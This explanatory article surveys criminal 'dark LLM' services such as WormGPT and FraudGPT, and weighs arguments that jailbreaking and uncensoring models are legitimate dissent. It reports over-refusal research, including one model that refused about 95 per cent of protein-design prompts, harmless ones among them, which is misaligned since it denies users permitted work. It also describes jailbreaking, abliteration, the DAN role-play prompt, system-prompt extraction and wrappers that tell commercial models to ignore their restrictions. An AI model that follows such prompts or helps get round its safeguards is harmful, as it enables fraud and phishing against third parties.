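# Criminal "dark LLM" services and the argument that jailbreaking is legitimate dissent

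## What is a "dark LLM", and what has it to do with the defence of jailbreaking?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text and code in reply to prompts. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and they decline some requests. A dark LLM is a chatbot or model marketed to criminals as free of such restrictions. The term describes the marketing, so it applies whatever model the product runs on, and even if no working product exists. Sellers have offered dark LLMs on criminal forums since 2023, under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, mostly for fraud and for writing malware (software that damages computers or breaks into them).

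Over the same years, other people have worked to get round the same restrictions for their own reasons. Some prompt commercial chatbots into answering requests they would normally refuse, which is called jailbreaking. Others download a model and remove its tendency to refuse. Some of these people openly defend this as resistance to rules that a handful of companies wrote for everybody. The dark LLM trade is awkward for them because they share methods, and sometimes software, with the criminals. How awkward it is depends on where refusals come from, who decides on them and whom they protect.

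### How a chatbot comes to refuse

An LLM that has only had its initial training on text does not reliably refuse any kind of request, so developers train it to refuse some afterwards. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely. If the raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to working instructions for a bomb, the model learns to refuse such requests, including many worded in ways that never came up in training. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write prompts that draw out harmful answers, then train the model to refuse those prompts.

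A refusal is therefore a trained tendency that fails in both directions. Some harmful requests get through, and users complain that the chatbot refuses innocent ones, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 story by the American broadcaster NPR.

Training alone is unreliable, so developers put further layers around the model, an approach that *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence in depth. One filter can scan the user's request and another can scan the answer. The company that hosts the model can also log conversations, look for patterns of abuse and suspend accounts. Here, "guardrails" means refusal training, filters, monitoring and bans together, though some writers use the word only for the real-time filters. AI developers reported that, for models released between April 2024 and July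 2025, attackers who had ten tries still got past the safeguards about half the time.

Fraud shows why the outer layers matter. An email that asks a customer to confirm a payment can be word for word the same whether a bank or a thief sends it. In its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that spamming and scamming are difficult to address through the model's behaviour because the harm lies in how people use the text afterwards. The company therefore deals with them mainly at the level of the whole system. In one of its examples, the model should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, but should not tell someone how to get away with shoplifting. A thief can pose as a shopkeeper, and OpenAI treats that as misuse by the person, who may lose their account, rather than as a fault in the model.

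The same document shows that OpenAI writes the policy. It ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, are at the top. They come only from the Spec, and nobody outside the company can override them. System-level rules are next, which OpenAI also sets but can vary with the product or the user's age. These are followed by the instructions of developers who build products on the model, and then those of users. Guidelines are last, and they are defaults that context alone can override, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate will get swearing without having to ask for it.

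In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec and organised it around five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model's work within them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the gravest prohibitions were unchanged and the ranking of authority was fundamentally the same. Most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and the company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck, though it still decides what to do with the answers. Google, Anthropic and xAI also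 train their models to refuse what they consider harmful or inappropriate. Some of these limits follow the law, while the rest were chosen by private companies.

### Three ways round a refusal

The words "jailbroken", "uncensored" and "dark" describe different acts, although people often use them interchangeably. A different person controls the model in each case.

Jailbreaking means prompting a model in a way that gets it to produce what its guardrails are meant to block. The usual target is a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers and is available to users through a website or an app. Suppose a novelist wants an explicit love scene between two adult characters. The chatbot declines, and the novelist rewords the request until it complies. This doesn't change the model, so the next person who asks plainly will be refused, and the novelist may be too the next day. The developer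 still controls the model and can read the conversation, train the next version to refuse that wording, and close the novelist's account. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, describes a kind of arms race in which people keep finding new jailbreaks and developers keep strengthening the guardrails in response.

Altering an open-weight model has a more lasting effect. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. These are the numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, and so does OpenAI, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the parameters of the models that run ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further on examples in which it complies, or can use abliteration, which edits the parameters directly to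 suppress refusal. An open-weight model that has been altered so that it seldom or never refuses is called an uncensored model.

A hobbyist who writes horror stories might run such a model on a home computer so that murder scenes no longer break off into a warning. This takes no clever wording, and every copy of the altered file behaves the same way. The safeguards outside the model are gone too, since the original developer cannot see what the hobbyist types, has no account to suspend and cannot recall the file. Quality suffers, because larger models generally give better results but, as Talos points out, need more computing power than many people have at home. Altering a model used to take expertise, but software now automates it, in as little as a few minutes according to Michigan Public.

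The buyer of a dark LLM pays a seller who claims to have dealt with the restrictions already, instead of rewording prompts or editing parameters. It is hard to know from outside what the buyer gets. It could be an uncensored model on the seller's own machines, a wrapper, or nothing. A wrapper is a service that resells access to someone else's model under its own name and with its own instructions, so the customer may be paying for somebody else's jailbreak of an ordinary commercial chatbot. Cisco Talos researchers tried to buy access to FraudGPT to study it. After considerable negotiation, the seller sent them a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" of the product's own login page. Talos concluded that the seller had no working product and was cheating customers. Several other would-be buyers reported the same experience.

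A single product can involve more than one of these acts. Talos classes OnionGPT as an uncensored LLM and illustrates it with an advertisement from the hacking forum Dread. OnionGPT is an uncensored model because of how it was made, and it is also a dark LLM because its seller looked for customers on a hacking forum.

Dark LLMs are part of a wider trade called crime as a service, in which specialists build tools and rent them to the people who commit the fraud or the break-in, so customers need money more than skill. Sellers borrow their terms from the ordinary software business. The seller of DarkestGPT charged from 0.0015 bitcoin for a month's subscription. The FraudGPT listing offered hosting for ten web pages a month, one virtual machine a month under the licence, a security-hole scanner for "PRO" customers only, and an add-on package at extra cost. These details all come from advertisements,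 and the FraudGPT seller could not supply Talos with a working login.

### Two refusals, and the word "paternalism"

Critics often complain that company guardrails are paternalistic, meaning that they restrict people's choices for their own good and against their will. Seat belt laws are a standard example of paternalism because they override drivers' choices for the drivers' own sake. Laws against drunk driving differ because they mainly protect everyone else on the road. Whether a chatbot's refusal is paternalistic likewise depends on whom it protects.

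In an example from OpenAI's Spec of October 2025, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. In the answer OpenAI approves, the model declines to be explicit and writes a tamer version. The explicit story would be legal, its characters are invented, and the only apparent reader is the user, so it is hard to name anyone the refusal protects, except perhaps the user.

OpenAI has recognised this concern. In the same document, it said it wanted to "avoid being paternalistic" and noted that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode". That month it announced that it would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that when critics objected, Altman, the company's chief executive, replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". 404 Media quotes more of his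 statement, in which he also promised to help users reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely in March 2026, and in September *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) described the restriction as still in force, with no launch date for an adult mode.

Whether the refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it, and the press accounts give three. OpenAI wanted first to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and of emotional attachment to a chatbot, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). So far as that reflects concern for the user's own welfare, it is paternalistic towards an adult who wants the story anyway. The news report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) also mentions worries about reputation, which are a matter of the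 company's own interests. A Crítica adds the difficulty of checking ages and keeping minors out, which would mean restricting adults for the sake of children. The train story may therefore fairly be called a case of paternalism, but only on the first of these reasons.

Critics who call refusals paternalistic are stretching the word a little, because it was made for prohibitions. A chatbot that declines to write a scene withholds a service, but the user can still write the scene unaided or take the request elsewhere. A state that banned a book containing the scene would be doing something much more severe. Calling refusals paternalistic is easier to accept where a few companies control most of the tools that people would turn to instead.

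Now the other refusal. Phishing is the sending of messages that impersonate a trusted sender, so that the recipient hands over a password or money. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email that imitates the payroll department of a named company, to go to that company's staff. ChatGPT declines to produce phishing emails, in the example that Talos gives. Getting the email would do the user no injury at all. The people at risk are the staff who would open it, and they have agreed to nothing. Whatever else may be wrong with this refusal, it is not paternalistic, because it restricts one person to protect others. (John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the rule that power may be used against a person's will only to prevent harm to others, divides cases along the same line.)

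The refusal could still be a mistake. Companies hire security testers to find out whether their staff fall for such messages, and a chatbot cannot check whether a user has been hired to do this. A tester who is refused can fairly complain that the chatbot is too cautious. Better ways of establishing who is asking would address that complaint, but they would not help the adult who wants the train story, who objects to anyone else making the decision.

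Calling a refusal paternalistic doesn't show that it is wrong either. OpenAI also instructs its models not to describe suicide methods to someone who asks for them. That rule is paternalistic by definition, because it restricts people for their own good, but most people would surely want to keep it.

Methods for getting past a refusal work regardless of these differences, which is a problem for the defenders of jailbreaking. Abliteration suppresses refusals in general, for phishing emails as well as love scenes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. Michigan Public also reports that a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Cisco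 Talos found criminals taking all three routes, but judged that many end up jailbreaking legitimate chatbots because uncensored models need too much hardware and sellers of dark LLMs so often cheat their customers. If criminals rely on the same techniques and models as novelists and hobbyists, it is unclear how far jailbreaking can still be defended as dissent from company policy.

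## What do defenders of jailbreaking and uncensored models argue?

Eric Hartford, who develops uncensored models, wrote one of the clearest defences of them. His *Uncensored Models*, published in 2023, explains how and why he made several. Many open models of the time had learned to hold a conversation from examples written by ChatGPT. Those examples included refusals, so the models learned to refuse too, and OpenAI's choices spread to models it had not made. Hartford judged that those choices followed American law and popular culture, with a liberal and progressive bias, though he offered no measurements.

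He conceded that OpenAI's alignment, the training that shapes what a model will and won't say, was "pretty good" for general purposes. He thought popular chatbots on public websites should resist dangerous questions, such as how to build a bomb or cook methamphetamine, and that refusals also protect the company legally and politically. His essay defends uncensored models that people download and run themselves, not the jailbreaking of public chatbots such as ChatGPT.

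People who jailbreak hosted chatbots have defended the practice themselves. Fortune (2023) described a website, run by Alex Albert, where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. Anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors were taking part in the hobby. One of the best-known jailbreakers since then is the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, formerly Pliny the Prompter. VentureBeat (2024), which interviewed Pliny, reported that they got round the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-4o within hours of its launch. Pliny does occasional paid work for AI companies and identifies as a "white hat", a hacker who looks for flaws so that someone can fix them. They also publish their jailbreaks for anyone to use.

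Defenders of jailbreaking and uncensored models make six arguments that are easy to confuse: pluralism, lost legitimate use, ownership, anti-paternalism, concentration of power, and the neutrality of tools. Some apply only to a copy of a model that the user runs at home, while others, if sound, would also apply to hosted chatbots.

### Pluralism

"Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," Hartford wrote, naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims among them. He denied that there is one correct set of values to build into a model, and saw no reason why it should be OpenAI's if there were. He proposed "composable alignment", in which someone first makes a model with no refusals and each group then adds the rules it wants. A religious publisher and a sex education charity could start from the same model and end up with assistants that refuse different things. Hartford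 argued that without an unaligned model to start from, these groups would have nothing to build on.

That last step is a claim about engineering, and it may be wrong. A group could also take an ordinary model and train over the refusals it dislikes. If that works about as well, pluralism requires models that people may alter, but not a publicly available model that refuses nothing. The argument also justifies unaligned models only as a starting point for further training, whereas Hartford released his for people to use as they were. Hartford also proposed deleting biased answers along with refusals, but a commenter on the essay objected that someone has to decide which answers are biased, and that person may replace OpenAI's bias with their own.

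There is better support for the premise that models carry their makers' values. Wang and Göksel pointed out in *AI Alignment Is Censorship* that DeepSeek's chatbot will not discuss Tiananmen Square. According to Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here's why that matters*, free speech scholar Jacob Mchangama and his team ran 268 prompts through popular LLMs and found that the models often applied inconsistent standards. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* examined how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia answer questions about political figures. It distinguishes hard censorship, which is a refusal, an error message or a canned reply, from soft censorship, which is an answer that leaves out or plays down something important. Hartford's method targets hard censorship, so a model that no longer refuses may still leave out the same facts, and the user has less reason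 to notice.

The pluralism argument mainly supports running one's own copy of a model. A jailbreak gets one person different answers for a while, but it doesn't give a community its own model. The argument is weaker in some fields, where people can already choose between models with very different policies.

### Lost legitimate use

Hartford's second complaint was that refusals block valid work. Novels contain murderers and torturers, he argued, and many models would not help write a story like *Game of Thrones*. He defended erotic roleplay as legal, whether or not others approve of it. He also argued that being curious about how a bomb works is very different from building one. Pliny told VentureBeat that jailbreaks unlock humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis. With the GPT-4o jailbreak, for instance, users could upload an X-ray and ask for a diagnosis.

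This argument applies to both hosted models and private copies, because a model that refuses legitimate requests is less useful wherever it runs. The argument depends on how often models refuse requests they should answer, a problem researchers call over-refusal, and the evidence on that has changed since Hartford wrote.

Early tests of over-refusal used harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The models had little room left to improve on the classic over-refusal sets. Jordan also took 265 requests that models had refused, all for something usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation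 of the same topic. The models no longer refused 263 of the rewritten requests. The curious reader Hartford had in mind can therefore often get an explanation now, even where a model withholds the working instructions.

Specialists fare worse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of task and changed only the target. One set asked for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein in the harmless version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the riskiest. All the prompts were framed as legitimate research. Given the same prompts, some models refused almost none and one refused about 95 per cent. At that rate, it must have refused most of the harmless prompts too.

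A model that rarely refuses may also have poor judgement. Weidener and colleagues added 15 plainly harmful prompts that any well-tuned model should refuse, and three models refused only about 1 per cent of the time. A better measure is the gap between how often a model refuses the riskiest prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the widest gap, at about 79 percentage points, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. The gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was 65 per cent smaller than for earlier versions, because on this test it refused more harmless prompts without getting better at refusing the risky ones. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in the same way, which the researchers took as a sign of stock refusals rather than case-by-case judgement.

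The researchers work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that has reason to want cooperative models. They also tested the models through APIs rather than the consumer apps. But they published the main prompts, so others can check the result, and a spread from near zero to 95 per cent is too wide to attribute to the researchers' interests.

The complaint about lost uses has thus weakened for everyday questions, but it remains strong for adult fiction, which OpenAI still restricts, and for some scientific work. Even in those areas, it is an argument for better refusals. A biologist who needs help with a human protein gains nothing from removing a model's refusal to write phishing emails, and may be able to get an answer from another company's model.

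Security research is a legitimate use that is harder to satisfy in this way, because researchers want to see what a model does without its guardrails. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public that unrestricted models help catch bad actors and study cybersecurity. Pliny makes a similar case for jailbreaking hosted models. According to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), Pliny said in December 2025 that even well-known researchers struggle to get versions without guardrails, so they need jailbreaks to explore what the models can do. Pliny has also called public jailbreaking a service to the companies, since it finds flaws before they get out of hand.

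Proper access for outside researchers would weaken that argument, although it might not satisfy Pliny, who wants the findings to be public. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast interview, records that Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic jailbreaking contest in a dispute that included a demand for open data. Publication weakens the comparison with ordinary security work, in which a white hat who reports a flaw expects the company to repair it. People with no research purpose could also use Pliny's published techniques, and Pliny told the TWiT hosts that many still worked a year later, sometimes on models Pliny had never touched.

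### Ownership

Hartford stated his third argument most bluntly: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He said his toaster toasts when he wants and his car drives where he wants, and he saw no reason why an AI on his own machine should decide which of his questions to answer.

The argument that whoever owns a machine should control it is strong for a model that someone runs privately. It doesn't extend to jailbreaking hosted chatbots, because they run on the company's machines and the same principle would give the company control.

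The ownership argument also doesn't cover everything that Hartford did with his own copies. Ownership covers using an altered model at home, but uploading it for strangers to download needs a further justification. It doesn't give anyone the right to use a thing against other people either. The argument is therefore weaker for a scam email, which affects the person who receives it, than for a horror story that stays on the author's laptop.

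### Anti-paternalism

Pliny told TWiT that they object to companies acting as "the arbiters of that which is acceptable". They believe that information should be free, with "maybe a few exceptions". They also told VentureBeat, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." That dislike explains why someone might spend months looking for jailbreaks, but it isn't a reason to think the refusals are wrong.

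*Life, Liberty, and the Right To Shitpost*, an essay in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls guardrails on controversial topics "paternalism". It objects to less than the jailbreakers do, opposing guardrails that governments impose or that outside organisations press on developers through voluntary codes, and leaving the rest largely to the market. A reader could accept this and still think OpenAI is entitled to decline a request. The essay also supports laws against synthetic child sexual abuse imagery and suggests a similar approach to fraud.

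Anti-paternalism can apply to a hosted chatbot or a private copy, but it stops being persuasive once somebody else is at risk. The defenders partly accept this. Reason names its exceptions, but Pliny did not say what theirs were when asked about their philosophy. In any case, a jailbreak that works on every kind of request also works on the exceptions. Pliny often tests jailbreaks by asking for a methamphetamine recipe, because all the companies forbid it and the answer is easy to verify.

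### Concentration of power

Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, objects to unequal access to unrestricted models. He told Michigan Public that if powerful people have them and nobody else does, this will "lock in power structure forever". Making every refusal sensible would not answer this objection, because it is about who the restrictions apply to. Weidmann is working to keep his program available in case platforms such as Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, remove altered ones.

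Mona Wang, who researches online censorship, and Kerem Göksel, an LLM engineer, developed the political side of the argument in an early 2025 essay for the online magazine Reboot. They observe that most debate about AI risk concerns models or users becoming too powerful, and leaves out the companies that make the models and the states that can pressure those companies. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states or corporations, and conclude that all AI alignment is censorship. Companies can censor a model when they choose its training text, train it further, or add filters and hidden instructions to the finished product. In the months before the 2024 US presidential election, for example, OpenAI used hidden instructions to tell ChatGPT to refuse general questions about how to register and vote.

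They expect the problem to be worse than on social media. American law makes it difficult to hold a platform liable for what its users post, but a company whose model produces the text may be liable for it, which gives the company a reason to refuse too much. They say people could freely share lock-picking diagrams on Instagram while ChatGPT would not discuss lock-picking. They also warn that new models inherit the restrictions of older ones by training on text the older models wrote, as Hartford noticed in 2023.

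On this definition, a filter that stops phishing emails is censorship too. Wang and Göksel accepted that censorship is not always objectionable, so calling a refusal censorship does not establish that it is wrong. Their case rested on the danger of abuse, and some of their examples were predictions, such as a chatbot that declines to help an American who urgently needs abortion care. They asked whether jailbreaking is a crime or an act of resistance and left the question open. They mostly proposed measures for institutions: transparency reports, a way to appeal against what a model suppresses, and funding for research on measuring censorship and getting around it.

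Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann have a similar worry, without the sweeping definition. In LMU's *The other side of AI safety*, a university article about their work, Ball explains that a method that reliably blocks dangerous content can also block legitimate information. According to MCML's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), those who decide what models may say gain influence as AI becomes a main route to information. These concerns apply even if present refusals aren't political, because a company or government could use the same controls to make them so.

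*Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Warwick, goes further and treats jailbreaking itself as resistance. It borrows the idea of counter-conduct from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for struggles inside a system of control that turn the system's own tools against it. Its main example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt from late 2022 that told ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. The prompt relied on the model's training to follow instructions to get it to disobey those rules. It also told the character that it would lose points whenever it refused, so the user replaced the company's raters as the judge of its answers.

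The dissertation draws on about 500 prompts and policy texts, chosen for close reading and not as a representative sample. They show how jailbreaks work as language, but not why people wrote them. The personas include drug lords, and political extremists whom users invoked to get hate speech. The term "counter-conduct" describes the form of a struggle, whether or not it is justified, so it would fit a fraudster who tricks a chatbot into writing a scam as well as a dissident. The dissertation's practical recommendation is more modest. It calls for companies to be more open and to design their rules together with users.

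The argument about concentration of power applies particularly well to one of Pliny's activities. Pliny extracts and publishes system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots, and compares this to getting an "ingredient list" for something that a billion people consume. These jailbreaks give people information about a company that they need in order to criticise its rules. It is much harder to see how a recipe for methamphetamine would help them do that.

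The argument applies to both hosted models and private copies, and real competition or outside control over the rules would weaken it. There is some competition. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the biology results show that companies restrict their models very differently. But Weidmann could reply that this competition is useful to him only while people remain free to download and alter the models.

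### "A tool is neutral"

Hartford ended his essay by telling readers they were responsible for whatever they did with a model's output, just as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. Weidmann compares AI models to search engines and told NPR that because they are tools, criminals will use them. On this view, the law should pursue people who commit fraud rather than restrict the software.

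Hartford used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate a reply to his own essay, and published it as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He explained that his human opponents had been shrill and that he wanted more civil criticism. The rebuttal covered the risk of misuse for harassment or incitement, and the question of what would happen if a hate group wanted its own model. It also rejected the toaster comparison, because AI can affect society far more widely. Hartford then had GPT-4 argue the other side. The argument in the second text was that societies let people drive despite the dangers, and punish those who drive badly. Hartford declared his own argument stronger and "of course, correct".

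The driving example supports his argument less than it seems to. Drivers need licences, cars must meet safety standards, and number plates help the police find whoever caused an accident. A downloaded model has no equivalent of a number plate. Punishing misuse afterwards is a good alternative to guardrails only if someone can detect and trace it.

Unlike a knife, a chatbot can also encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told Michigan Public that some altered models respond to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm, and he worried about the effect on an isolated person. Evidence that this effect is common would count heavily against the claim that a model only carries out what its user has already decided to do, as would evidence that models let offenders do things they otherwise could not.

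Neutrality is more plausible for a private copy of a model than for a hosted chatbot, where the company runs the model for every request. Pliny, who works mostly on hosted models, is less certain than Hartford about who is to blame. When VentureBeat asked about deepfakes of Taylor Swift, Pliny wondered whether the person who wrote the prompt, the model's maker or the model itself was responsible, and did not choose.

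Pliny's defence of jailbreaking hosted models relies more on the claim that guardrails achieve little. The notes to the Latent Space interview call them "security theater". Pliny told TWiT that if a company blocked jailbreaks, a malicious user would switch to an open-weight model and train it for the task, so the guardrails would mainly hinder honest people. Pliny acknowledged that this might be different if the big companies were far ahead of open models.

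The claim also depends on how criminals behave, and Cisco Talos judges that many of them still end up jailbreaking legitimate chatbots. Guardrails still hinder these criminals, and a published jailbreak helps criminals get past them. If Pliny is right that serious criminals will move to altered open-weight models, that is a problem for Hartford and Weidmann, who want such models to be freely available.

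## What has been sold under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT?

WormGPT was the first dark LLM to become famous. A programmer who called himself Last offered it on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum with a market in hacking tools, and promised fast replies, privacy and no censorship.

WormGPT went on sale in late June 2023, about three months after Last announced it, though published accounts disagree about the date. *Hype vs. Reality*, which Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote for the security company Trend Micro, draws on the forum posts and reports that Last announced the project in March 2023 and released it in June. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), a threat intelligence company's history of the product, dates the sales post to 28 June. The July dates seem to come from the publicity. Netenrich's *FraudGPT* gives the launch date as 13 July, which is when, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals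 are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023), the security company SlashNext published a report on WormGPT. LevelBlue, another security company, dates WormGPT to March 2021, which must be a slip, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

### Six weeks of WormGPT

Last, who sold WormGPT, asked €100 for a month, €550 for a year, or €5,000 to set up a private copy. He was a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had previously sold Arctic Stealer, malware that steals data and records what its victims type. He told Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, that other coders did most of the work on WormGPT and that roughly 200 customers had paid for it. The customer count is his own claim, but it is consistent with WormGPT's revenue of more than $28,000 in two months.

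His description of the product changed with his audience. In the launch post, he wrote that WormGPT "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". A month later, after bad press, he announced on his Telegram channel, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" (A black hat is a hacker who breaks the law.) He told Krebs on Security that he had blocked requests about murder, kidnapping, drug trafficking, child abuse material, financial crime and ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He was also trying to block business email compromise, a fraud in which a thief poses as a manager or supplier to get a false invoice paid. He was adding these restrictions within weeks of the launch, but in late July he was still telling a forum user that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

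Eric Hartford and other hobbyists also call their models "uncensored", and Last, like Hartford, disclaimed responsibility for any harm that users did. The original sales post and the choice of forum are much better evidence of what Last was selling than the word or the disclaimer, which could accompany either a novelist's writing aid or a product for fraudsters.

Last closed WormGPT on 8 August 2023, after six weeks on sale. Krebs on Security published its interview and identified him the same day. He blamed the media attention, and SOCRadar counts more than a hundred outlets that covered the service.

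### FraudGPT and the rush of imitators

FraudGPT appeared on Telegram on 22 July 2023, while WormGPT was in the news. Its seller, who used the name CanadianKingpin12, had opened his Telegram channel a month earlier. Netenrich, the security company that first reported on the product, suggested that he wanted his own sales outlet because the operators of criminal marketplaces often shut them down and take their users' money. He advertised help with phishing pages, malware that antivirus programs would not detect, and lists of shops where stolen payment cards would work. He asked $200 for a month or $1,700 for a year and claimed more than 3,000 confirmed sales.

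That sales figure is hard to believe. Sancho and Ciancaglini followed a Telegram channel named Cashflow Cartel, where adverts for an AI service also began on 22 July. The first posts already claimed more than 3,000 successful users, before the service had a name. On 27 July the channel offered FraudGPT at $90 a month, alongside DarkBARD at $100, DarkBERT at $110 and a lifetime subscription to DarkGPT at $200. The person running the channel claimed to be only a reseller and did not clearly explain how the four products differed. All the offers had gone by some point in August.

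Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that any of the four was a new model, because WormGPT had taken a team months to build and one channel was offering all four at once. They found promotional posts and demonstration videos for FraudGPT but no proof that it worked. Cisco Talos tried to buy it, but the login failed, and Talos came to a harsher conclusion about the seller. SiliconANGLE reported prices from $90 to $200 a month, and an analyst at the security company Trustwave could not tell whether greed, marketplace rules or imitators explained the range.

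The name FraudGPT is still in use. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026*, a market survey by the security company Rapid7, calls it a staple of the underground economy and says most buyers use it to organise fraud, for example by writing scam scripts or designing fake pages, rather than to build complicated malware. This need not contradict the Talos account, because different people may well have sold different things under that name. But Rapid7 illustrates its claim with a picture of a website, which is weaker evidence than Talos's failed purchase.

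More names followed within days. On 28 July someone promoted WolfGPT in Arabic on Telegram as better than both WormGPT and ChatGPT. XXXGPT, at $90 a month, appeared the next day on the forum XSS, where nobody posted a question or a review. Evil-GPT went on sale for $10 on another forum, BreachForums, on 9 August, the day after WormGPT closed, as an alternative to it. One forum user who said he had tried Evil-GPT reported that it needed an OpenAI key, a code that lets a program use OpenAI's models at the account holder's expense, so it was probably a wrapper around ChatGPT. Another user said $10 might still be a bargain if the seller supplied an anonymous key and kept the jailbreaks up to date.

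When other customers asked these products for something plainly illegal, many of the replies contained ChatGPT's usual disclaimers, according to SOCRadar, and forum members began to accuse the sellers of grabbing cash. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, which examined four prominent forums and marketplaces, also found users alleging that such tools were scams.

### Why the WormGPT name outlived the product

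By 2024, criminal shops were selling WormGPT in an "original" version 1, an "advanced" version 2 and an "ultimate" version 3. Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote in *Surging Hype* that the sellers did not explain the differences, and that they themselves could not tell whether the new versions continued the old project or only used its name.

*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) describes how the security company Cato Networks gained access to two later Telegram chatbots that sellers had advertised on BreachForums as WormGPT, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. The chatbots ran on models from two ordinary AI companies rather than the original WormGPT's model, with instructions telling the models to ignore their restrictions.

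The WormGPT name also moved to the open web, where SOCRadar found two public sites, wormgpt.ai and wormgpt.net, with pricing pages and no verifiable connection to Last. The operators of a third site, wrmgpt.com, were looking for investors instead of subscribers. They claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 people for an "unconstrained" LLM, but Ciancaglini and Sancho treated that figure with suspicion in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*. Xanthorox, a rival service priced at $300 a month, reportedly began after its operator fell out with one of the groups using the WormGPT name.

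The name was worth stealing partly because the original seems to have been genuine. Sancho and Ciancaglini judged it most likely the only custom-made LLM mentioned on Hack Forums, and SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) reports that Trend Micro had still found no other criminal LLM by May 2024. The press coverage mattered at least as much, because although it drove Last out of business, it also gave anyone who wanted such a tool a name to search for.

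Nobody could defend the WormGPT name either, because Last had abandoned the project and was trying to distance himself from it, and a seller of criminal tools can hardly sue over a trademark. An anonymous seller can use a famous name to get customers' attention for free, then switch to another name once customers complain. Rapid7 describes WormGPT as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI, and most of the other "GPT" labels as disposable.

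### The services of 2025 and 2026

WormGPT 4 was the most businesslike of the copies. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined it in November 2025. Its sellers had begun promoting it around 27 September on Telegram and on forums such as DarknetArmy. They charged $50 for a month, $175 for a year and $220 for life, and offered buyers the full source code. Two years earlier, Last had wanted €5,000 for a private installation. Because lifetime access cost only $45 more than a year, the sellers may not have expected to stay in business for long. They would neither confirm nor deny that they were jailbreaking somebody else's model.

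KawaiiGPT ("kawaii" is Japanese for "cute") was free. Unit 42 first identified it in July 2025 on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and had it running in under five minutes. The chatbot greets its user with baby talk before it produces a phishing email. Its creator presented it as a custom-built model, but Unit 42 did not confirm this. Ciancaglini and Sancho report that it is a wrapper that passes requests to commercial models, including DeepSeek and Google's Gemini.

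DIG AI was also free. The security company Resecurity found it on 29 September 2025, and Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports its findings. The service ran on Tor, a network that hides the location of websites and their visitors, and required no account. Its operator, known as Pitch, said it was based on "ChatGPT Turbo". Pitch also ran a criminal marketplace and promoted DIG AI there, and Resecurity found banners for it on other markets that sold drugs and stolen payment data. Some tasks took three to five minutes, which Resecurity attributed to limited computing power. It suggested that Pitch could solve this by charging for a faster service.

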